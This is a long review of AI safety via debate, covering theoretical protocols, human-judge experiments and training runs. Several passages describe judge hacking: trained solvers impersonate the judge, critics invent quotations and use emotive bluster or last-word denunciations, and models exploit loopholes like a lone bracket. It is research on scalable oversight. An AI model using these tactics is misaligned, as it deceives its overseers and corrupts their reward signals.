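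The more fragile an argument is, the larger ρ has to be. It must be large enough that if each small claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its statements to be true has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if its ρ is small.

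An honest prover can always win if it can break its claim into smaller ones in a stable way and knows the answers to all of them. When there is no such breakdown, the protocol rejects even a correct argument because it cannot distinguish that argument from an obfuscated lie. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. A developer who used this protocol would therefore lose some true answers but should not end up rewarding false ones. The developer could also tell whether training had worked, because the prover's average reward reaches a known threshold only if it usually answers correctly.

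The protocol would probably be hard to use. With five levels of smaller claims, the reward guaranteed to an honest prover is only 1/4,096 of the stake in the last round if ρ is 4, and one millionth if ρ is 10. Such a small reward would be difficult to train on. The proven limit on the estimator's effort also contains a factor that grows very fast with the number of pieces in each step, from about 33,000 for five pieces to over a billion for ten. An estimator might need much less effort than this, but nobody has proved it.

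The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the three original authors on the revised version of July 2026.

### Arguments that are too sensitive

The same three researchers then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent either show that the claimant's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the claimant loses, or pick one of the smaller claims at random and continue the debate there.

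Suppose an AI has written a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption, and the judge will accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. The AI says that 66 of them do. If most of them actually don't, at most 49 support the assumption, so the AI must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false report. Ten random picks would find at least one about 95% of the time, even if the opponent didn't know beforehand which reports were false.

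If the AI says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false report is enough to overturn the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50 papers to be sure, so it objects that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and it wins the debate. Rejecting such arguments seems reasonable when the evidence consists of human judgements, because an argument that fails if one judgement out of 50 is mistaken is not a good reason to believe its conclusion.

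The chance that a debate catches a lie shrinks each time claims are broken into smaller ones. If the chance is 1 in 4 at each of five levels, a single debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the lie, and a judge would need about 3,100 debates to be 95% sure of catching it. Checking everything would take far more work, because if each claim splits into 99 smaller ones, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest of the five levels.

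This method stops helping in cases like the invoice dispute, where the total is right only if both halves are right and the error may be in either one. An opponent who picks halves at random has a 1 in 2 chance of choosing the half with the error at each step, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so ten times in a row. That is no better than opening one invoice at random. The original procedure is much more efficient here because the opponent can work out which half is wrong. Opponents who can't do this lose that advantage whenever the answer depends on one hidden mistake.

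The protocol of Li and colleagues improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every question, while the older protocol's holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the estimator in the older protocol may need a different strategy for each dishonest prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier and more stable.

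They also proved that any procedure that treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside, needs about as many checks as theirs. Mathematicians have got round similar limits for computer programs by using the program's code, but human judgement has no code to read. Li and colleagues mention a different approach by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in which a single AI proves its answers without an opponent. It works if the calculation can tolerate errors in a small share of the judgements it relies on, or if those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern.

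### Errors that a debater can steer towards

All these protocols end with a person answering a small question, and the proofs assume that the answer is right. Suppose the judge in the invoice dispute would read 1,023 of the 1,024 invoices correctly, but would misread £1,200 as £7,200 on the other because of the handwriting. On randomly chosen invoices, this judge is right 99.9% of the time. A claimant who knows about the weakness can overstate the total by £6,000 by claiming that this invoice is for £7,200. When the opponent narrows the dispute to that invoice, the judge wrongly sides with the claimant. A dishonest opponent can also get a true total rejected, by always picking the half that contains the same invoice.

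The judge's average accuracy is a poor predictor of who will win, because the outcome depends on a single question that the debaters choose. If a dishonest debater can find even one kind of question that people reliably get wrong, it may be able to win every time. Exploiting a judge's systematic errors to win approval is known as judge hacking.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) considered debates that repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that this work showed systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. Voudouris and colleagues argued that a protocol has to withstand the worst question a debater can reach, not just the typical one. They called for solutions and suggested on theoretical grounds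 that diverse juries could help.

A jury helps when its members make mistakes independently. If each of seven judges has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. But a dishonest debater looks for questions that judges get wrong together. If all seven misread the same handwriting, the vote is unanimous and wrong, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help. A jury therefore protects against judge hacking only to the extent that its members have different weaknesses on the questions a debater would choose, so that the judges who are fooled can be outvoted.

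A diverse jury of AI judges is hard to assemble. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly AI judges' errors correlate, on a scale from 0 (the errors are independent) to 1 (the judges always err together). For juries made up of copies of one model, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 in one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 in another. At 0.95, seven judges provide hardly more information than one. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

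Irving and colleagues had already proposed in 2018 using majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, training people to judge, and not using debate for questions on which people are unreliable. Voudouris and colleagues left open how a jury should weigh its members' confidence, whether members should discuss the case before voting, and whether juries should mix people with AI. Carro and colleagues tested several such designs, with mixed results.

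### What mathematics cannot establish

Some of the untested assumptions are about AI. Training has to find something close to ideal play, and the two sides have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues also worried that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Two models that have both become honest might lose the ability to expose lies, so one could start lying again and win for a while. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to call an AI system safe: that the model has become good at debating, that being good at debating means it is mostly honest, that it will stay about as honest once people use it, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

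Whether good debaters are honest depends largely on the people who judge them, and proofs about computer programs can't establish how people behave. The most basic assumption is that human answers to the small questions would add up to a good answer to the large one. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving describes the theory as starting from a full procedure that would give a safe answer but takes too much work to carry out. Debate is meant to reach the same answer with much less human work. If the people who answer the small questions share a moral blind spot, both the full procedure and a perfect debate reach the wrong conclusion. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats moral blind spots, limited attention and flawed reasoning as sources of systematic error and includes research on how to design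 around them.

Debate also depends on the judge following its rules, under which an AI can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. This lets a short exchange stand for a long one. But if one AI makes a moving argument and a weaker one, and its opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, a human judge may still believe the moving one. Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

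Judges may also have to rule on things they don't understand. In a dispute about a long mathematical proof, the last step might be that a certain object is unique because it is a left adjoint and left adjoints are unique. Someone who doesn't know what a left adjoint is can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and wondered whether one side could slip in a statement that only looks logical. In a debate of a hundred statements, there is also a risk that the judge can follow any three in a row but not the whole argument.

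The theory does not account for an AI that manipulates the judge instead of arguing. Irving and colleagues thought it unlikely that one short sentence could talk a person into something dangerous, so they wanted statements to be brief enough for the opponent to point out the attempt before it succeeded. This assumes that the judge would believe the warning. They inferred from the PSPACE theorem that if the judge is good enough, only the AIs' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but the theorem does not show whether people are good enough.

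## Whether people judge more accurately after an AI debate

Debate can protect people only if they recognise the truth more often after hearing two AI systems argue than they would have otherwise. Researchers test this with questions that have known answers. They ask a person for an answer, show them a debate in which each AI defends a different answer, and then ask again. Some also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong and the person questions it.

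### Earlier experiments, 2022 to 2024

The early results, which Carro and colleagues summarise, depended heavily on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make people more accurate on hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement with AI debaters in 2024. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, and people without expertise got up to 88% of the questions right, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

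The hidden text probably explains much of this success. Debaters can quote passages that the judge knows to be genuine, so the text serves the same purpose as the invoices in the dispute over the £30,000. Without a hidden text, the results were mixed. In a 2024 study with AI judges, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question alone. This matters because many of the questions on which an AI might mislead an official have no single document that settles them.

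### Judges who already hold a view

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who start with a strong opinion. They screened 650 people and recruited 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite scientific sources, and the judges could ask questions in every round. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

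Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper reports that debate helped mainstream judges most because it compares accuracy after debates with accuracy after consultancies. By that measure, debate's advantage was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and only 4.7 points among sceptics, which could be due to chance. The groups differed because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. The published version also covers claims about climate change, and Rahman and colleagues put debate's overall lead at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

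The consultancy results show how much a persuader with no opponent can mislead judges. The table gives the share of judges who ended up with the right answer.

| | Consultant argued for the right answer | Consultant argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge was right at first | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| Judge was wrong at first | 74.7% | 18.9% |

An unopposed AI consultant arguing for a false answer changed the minds of about half the judges who had been right. In debates, where a second AI argued for the true answer, only 12% to 20% of initially correct judges switched, depending on how confident they had been. Having an opponent therefore made false arguments much less persuasive, but it also weakened true ones. A consultant arguing for the true answer persuaded three-quarters of the judges who had been wrong, while debates corrected between a third and three-fifths of them.

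Whether people judge more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single consultant depends on how often the consultant is right. Combining the figures in the table shows that judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. With a consultant that is right half the time, the average is 60%. If people responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 79% of the time, more often than after debates. The two methods are equally accurate when the consultant is right about 70% of the time.

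Debate therefore seems most useful to people who fear that an adviser is misleading them on the question at hand. People with an ordinary, fairly reliable assistant would judge less accurately if they made it argue against a copy of itself.

Debate also left people with more sensible levels of confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they talked to a single adviser. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is worse than the judges did after debates but better than they did after consultancies.

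These results come from only 68 people, each of whom judged many claims, and from a model that is now old.

### Advisers that are usually right

A harder test, known as open consultancy, lets the AI choose which answer to defend, since real advisers are not wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Confirmation Bias*. They began with an encouraging 2022 finding by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone.

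Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than people who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6). People who sent none did best. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

That strategy can produce a good score without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of true-or-false questions and guesses the rest, which gives 70% accuracy. An AI is also right 70% of the time, on every kind of question. If the person answers the questions they know and defers to the AI on the rest, the pair will be right 82% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7). But the person will never catch the AI's mistakes on questions whose answers they don't know, and those are the only mistakes by a superhuman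 adviser that are likely to mislead them.

The main experiment gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave an initial view, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers told them the AI was right most of the time. Half also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

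This help made no overall difference. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people who spent around 16 hours on research did no better than if they had accepted all of its answers.

After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. One participant who had backed a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose a non-expert has a 10% chance of finding the flaw in a wrong answer and never finds one in a right answer. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing should become 77% confident. The participants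 often lacked the knowledge to recognise a flaw, and experts thought only 39% of the AI's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers came closer to debate. They gave 192 people questions from the same fields and let them chat with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read one AI-written argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, roughly matching the AI.

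Recchia and colleagues did not test debates in which the two sides reply to each other, and they say they can conclude little about such methods from their results. But they knew of no published study in which any method had helped human judges beat open consultancy with a leading model. Their results also suggest that judges who know which answer the AI prefers may favour it before the debate begins, so it would be safer not to tell them.

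### Judges who know little about the subject

Carro and colleagues published the results of five experiments with 507 people in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments on which most people have no firm opinion, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. Judges first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. They then chose between two more specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market, or that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.

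Judges in the debate experiment then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three statements of up to 100 words. The debate involved no hidden text. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges in the consultancy experiment questioned a single copy, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

These percentages are based on quite small numbers of people. Of the 92 judges who read a debate, 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

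There is better evidence for debate in who changed their minds:

| | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were more than three times as likely to switch as people who had been right, but after a consultancy the two groups were about equally likely to switch. This matches what Rahman and colleagues found with a different AI and subject. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100 without making people more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

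Debate did not fully overcome mistaken beliefs. Judges who started with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, which is still worse than guessing. In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether they learned anything they could apply to other questions.

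The design may have made lying harder than usual. Carro and colleagues worried that AI systems trained to be truthful would drift towards agreement, so they required each debater to defend the general statement behind its specific one. The AI arguing that the government had merely paid for research also had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Its opponent could answer by citing Concorde. An AI that could choose its own lie would probably have admitted that Concorde existed and told a smaller lie. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

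### Voting and discussion

Combining several people's judgements might reduce mistakes. Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had read debates in three of their experiments and sorted them into 72 hypothetical groups of three who had read debates on the same question. A majority vote would have been right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

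The 65.3% was the best result for human judges in the study, but it doesn't show that voting is much better than relying on one person. Weighting the votes by confidence only raised the number of groups that were right from 45 to 47. The groups also mixed people from three experiments, and individuals did better in some of these than in others. In one, 127 judges were right 63.0% of the time after the debate, before they had spoken to anyone else, which is close to the groups' result. A fair test would compare votes and individual verdicts among the same people.

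One would expect voting to improve accuracy modestly. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 65% of the time. But voting strengthens whatever tendency a group already has, so if a question is misleading enough that each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 35% of the time.

The 127 judges were no more accurate after talking in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the question with two AI systems that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and confidence rose again.

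Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges and instructed some of the judges to hold a false belief. Single AI judges showed no consistent gain from debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, a judge in the minority was about twice as likely to abandon a right answer during discussion as to abandon a wrong one. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas, minority judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports the idea that a jury needs members with different weaknesses, though the experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference.

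### Rhetorical tricks

In all these experiments, the two debaters followed the same instructions and had the same means of persuasion. Liu and colleagues instead gave one side an advantage unrelated to the truth. Their 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story, without seeing the story, and chose between two suspects. In one story, a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet has stolen a diamond necklace, and the other suspect is a colonel with large pockets.

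Each debate had six turns. Both sides set the scene, made their case and answered the other side's, and neither was allowed to invent facts. The researchers wrote a plain version of each debate, then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tricks: anchoring (tying everything back to the opening facts), fallacious reasoning, technical jargon or padding. They used each trick equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect.

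The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that seemed likely to work. Six AI models judged both the plain and the rewritten version of each debate. The debate went into the study if at least one model moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away. Otherwise, the researchers generated a new version and tried again. In the story of a missing quarterback, for example, three of the six models picked the culprit after the plain debate, but only one did after a version in which the side accusing the innocent suspect used jargon.

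When the side that spoke first used a trick, 66.9% of people agreed with that side, compared with 49.7% when the other side used one. Half of this difference, 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards whichever side used the trick. The estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each was too uncertain to establish that that trick worked.

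The first side should have done best when it used a trick, but it did slightly better, at 70.8%, in plain debates, where neither side used one. Only 72 people read the plain debates, so this difference may be due to chance. The evidence for the effect therefore comes from comparing debates where one side used a trick with debates where the other side did, and the study provides little evidence of how much a trick adds to a plain argument.

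The screening kept only tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge, so jargon or padding that an AI happened to use might have less effect than the 8.6 points measured here.

Few people recognised the tricks. They reported noticing biased argument in 55% of the altered debates, but also in 49% of the plain ones. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate identified the side that had used the trick. These people were less likely to agree with that side (48% against 63%). Spotting a trick may protect people, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the right side were no better at finding the culprit. Being familiar with the trick or having experience of judging debates didn't help either.

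Judges' confidence didn't predict their accuracy either. Those who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, however, judges whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Relying only on confident verdicts could therefore work well for some debates and fail for others.

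Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. They attribute this to speaking order. But the same side went first in every version of a given story, so two stories always began with the true accusation and two with the false one. The stories that began with the true accusation may just have been easier.

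The kind of evidence people relied on may matter more. Among those who explained their verdict in the necklace story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of those 16 had reasoned that the colonel's pockets gave him an opportunity. Judges might do better using a checklist to look for physical evidence, but in the quarterback story the people who relied on such evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

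### How debate can help and still be open to abuse

Carro and colleagues tested whether people judge better after a debate than before it, and whether a lone adviser helps as much. Liu and colleagues tested whether style can change who wins a debate, without testing whether debate itself helps. Debate can improve people's judgement and style can still change who wins, so the two sets of findings are compatible, although they seem to point in opposite directions.

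Suppose the honest side wins 60 out of 100 debates when both sides argue plainly, and a trick wins about nine more debates for the side that uses it. The honest side will then win 51 if only the liar uses the trick, and 69 if only the honest side does. If both use it equally often, the honest side will still win 60 on average, but the verdicts in individual debates will depend more on style. Something close to this happened with the detective stories. People judged correctly about 51% of the time with or without tricks, because the tricks helped the side accusing the real culprit as often as the other side.

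A score of 51% also means that these debates hardly helped people, since guessing would have given 50%. That is some evidence against debate, but the test was hard. For each story, the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Both sides had the same facts, so neither could expose something the other had hidden, and a rival should be most useful when it can do that.

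The researchers also rewrote one side's arguments without updating the other side's, so an honest opponent had no chance to point out empty jargon or a fallacy. Irving and colleagues had relied on opponents to do this. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to tricks that nobody points out, but a real debate might reduce the effect if judges believed the opponent's warnings.

The researchers also did not give the same tricks to a lone adviser. The tricks would probably work at least as well there, since no one would be arguing the other side. Even without deliberate trickery, an unopposed false argument in the COVID-19 experiment won over about half the people who had been right. Debate cut this share to between 12% and 20%. If both figures applied to the same questions, a nine-point loss to rhetoric would cancel only part of that improvement.

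A steady nine-point advantage from jargon may matter little to a person judging one debate, but it is a serious problem for a developer who uses verdicts as rewards. A model that takes part in thousands of debates could learn to use jargon every time, whichever side it is on.

### How these debaters compare with superhuman ones

None of the AI systems in these studies had practised deceiving human judges. They argued for false answers because the researchers told them to, and they had no information about what the judges believed beforehand. The COVID-19 debaters mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely told stories, built rapport or appealed to empathy. Newer models are more capable than all of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest.

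More capable debaters might not make judges less accurate, because the honest side would also get better at finding flaws in its opponent's case and explaining them clearly. Khan and colleagues found evidence for this: judges did better when debaters were more persuasive. But their debaters had a text to quote, which limited what a liar could say. It is less clear that persuasive skill gives the honest side an advantage when the judge has nothing reliable to check.

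The debate format's word limit would also restrain a superhuman persuader. Much of AI's advantage over expert humans comes from writing nearly 300 words in each reply, and debaters in the study of unfamiliar technologies had about that many for an entire debate. Developers can impose the same limit, which would keep judges from being overwhelmed by the amount of text, but some true answers may take more than 300 words to defend.

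The limit offers less protection against a debater that can predict how a judge will react. Liu and colleagues did not compare their screened tricks with unscreened ones, so nobody knows how much the screening added. But a superhuman debater could do similar screening before every statement, with many more attempts and a more accurate model of the judge.

The questions were also much easier than those for which people would need debate most. Someone with an encyclopaedia could find out whether supersonic aircraft exist. Researchers need questions with known answers to tell whether the judges were right, so somebody can already check those answers without a debate. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions involved unfamiliar facts instead of long chains of reasoning. They also measured how debate performs on average over a fixed set of claims, whereas a debater trying to deceive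 would steer towards the claims its judge was worst at assessing.

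## What happens when AI systems are trained to win debates

The AI debaters in these experiments did not learn from the verdicts. When a model trains on debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed, each verdict changes how it argues the next time. The reward depends only on the judge's decision, so a trick that sways the judge gets the same reward as a good argument, even if the model first used it by accident.

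### How training finds a judge's weak points

The judge in this kind of training is usually another AI, and AI judges have some strange weaknesses. Some accept a single curly bracket as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against several AI judges to see which of a judge's mistakes it would exploit first. The best predictor was the number of rewards a trick could be expected to earn at the start of training:

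number of answers × share of answers that use the trick × chance that the judge accepts it.

In one test, the judge accepted the bracket as the answer to 69% of problems and the words "Thought process:" as the answer to 86%, but the model wrote the bracket several times as often. Suppose it used the bracket in 4% of its answers and the words in 1%. In a training step of 256 answers, the model would be rewarded about seven times for the bracket and about twice for the words. The model first learned to use the bracket and later switched to the words, which the judge accepted more often.

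In the main experiment, the model exploited the judge in 12 training runs. The formula correctly predicted the first trick in all 12, while the judge's error rate alone predicted it in six. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. Training compared several attempts at the same problem, and on a hard one, the attempt that used the trick was often the only one the judge accepted, so training reinforced it more strongly. This is a bad sign for scalable oversight, since people need the most help with hard problems.

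The researchers had to plant these tricks in the model before training. Until then, it had used one in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for training to reinforce them. A model may therefore not exploit a judge's weakness if it never tries the right trick, though a longer training run gives it more chances to.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained. Training a model to argue without an opponent brought no such gain. But the researchers assigned the answers that debaters had to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model that chooses its own answers would learn to choose true ones.

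In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task properly.) One AI, the solver, writes a solution, and another, the critic, writes a short critique of it. The judge reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is right. It does this eight times, and if six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

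A single model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where the true answers replaced the judge.

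When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. It wrote comments in the voice of the judge or of a nonexistent critic, used authoritative language and claimed that some problems were flawed. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval of the solver kept rising, while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell.

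With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly constant for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table gives accuracy on problems the model had not seen in training.

| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy | Later in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near its peak |
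| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers (2.1 points out of 4.7). The gain is small, but comparing peak accuracy understates the benefit, because a developer without the true answers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and might keep training a solver that was getting worse.

Some of the judge's resilience may have come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and they used only half of each batch of examples to teach the solver to solve problems. Both changes give the solver fewer chances to discover tricks in a given number of training steps. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the critic kept the judge accurate.

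Judge hacking is hard to prevent partly because a single trick, such as pretending to be the judge, can work on any mathematics problem, while each problem needs its own solution. When the researchers trained the solver on a fifth of the problems, it learned less mathematics that carried over to new problems and hacked the judge sooner.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic's standard instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. A critic instructed simply to argue against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

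Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in principle in a shorter article with the same title as the paper. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth of the case. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate, so a critic may even lie if this makes the solver more accurate. This use of debate differs from one in which a person reads both sides.

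Even so, the critic must not win all the time. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A right solution then earns 0.5 more than a wrong one on average, and the solver can learn from the difference. If long critiques push these figures down to 4% and 2%, the difference shrinks to 0.02, and chance variation in the verdicts can easily hide it.

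The researchers told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised it for going over. All three limits kept the solver accurate, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more bold text and sometimes dominated the debate. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to write one that will withstand any attack.

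Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. But a strict limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. For example, a missing case in a proof may take more than 150 words to describe to a judge that couldn't have written the proof. A developer who doesn't know the right answers would also struggle to tell whether a limit is too loose or too tight.

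### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. Their solver's accuracy rose too, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its last statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

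The solver could keep improving because it learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. It can still learn from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones even slightly more often. However, that judge's verdicts would be a poor guide if used directly.

Several differences in the set-up may explain why the critic did more damage here. Kenton and colleagues point to the problems, which were so easy that the model could already solve nearly all of them and the judge could already recognise the right answers. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or around 600 words. If a model already judges solutions almost perfectly, it has little to learn about finding real mistakes, and bluster may be its easiest way to win more often.

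The critics could also write statements of up to 768 tokens, several times the longest critique that Google DeepMind allowed. In the longer version, the critic had the last word, whereas Google DeepMind's longer version ended with the solver's reply. Neither team varied all these features one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most. The two experiments' results are also more similar than the headline findings suggest, because Google DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge until the researchers limited the length of its critiques.

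Prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, did worse in a small study. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used a one-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, to play both roles on reading-comprehension questions. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that the problem goes beyond the model's size, because training may be unable to find a strategy that is best in theory. They may be right, but models this small often struggle to follow the rules of such a game, and without training, theirs sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

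### Weaker judges and extra rounds

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems by itself. With this judge, a solver without a critic very quickly learned to cheat. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply helped further, bringing its accuracy close to what it had achieved with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round didn't help with the normal judge.

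In the debates, the critic invented quotations, claimed that the solver had misread the problem and wrote in capitals. When the solver could reply, it also wrote in capitals, used bold text and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides. The solver could at least use its reply to expose an invented quotation, which a weak judge had tended to believe.

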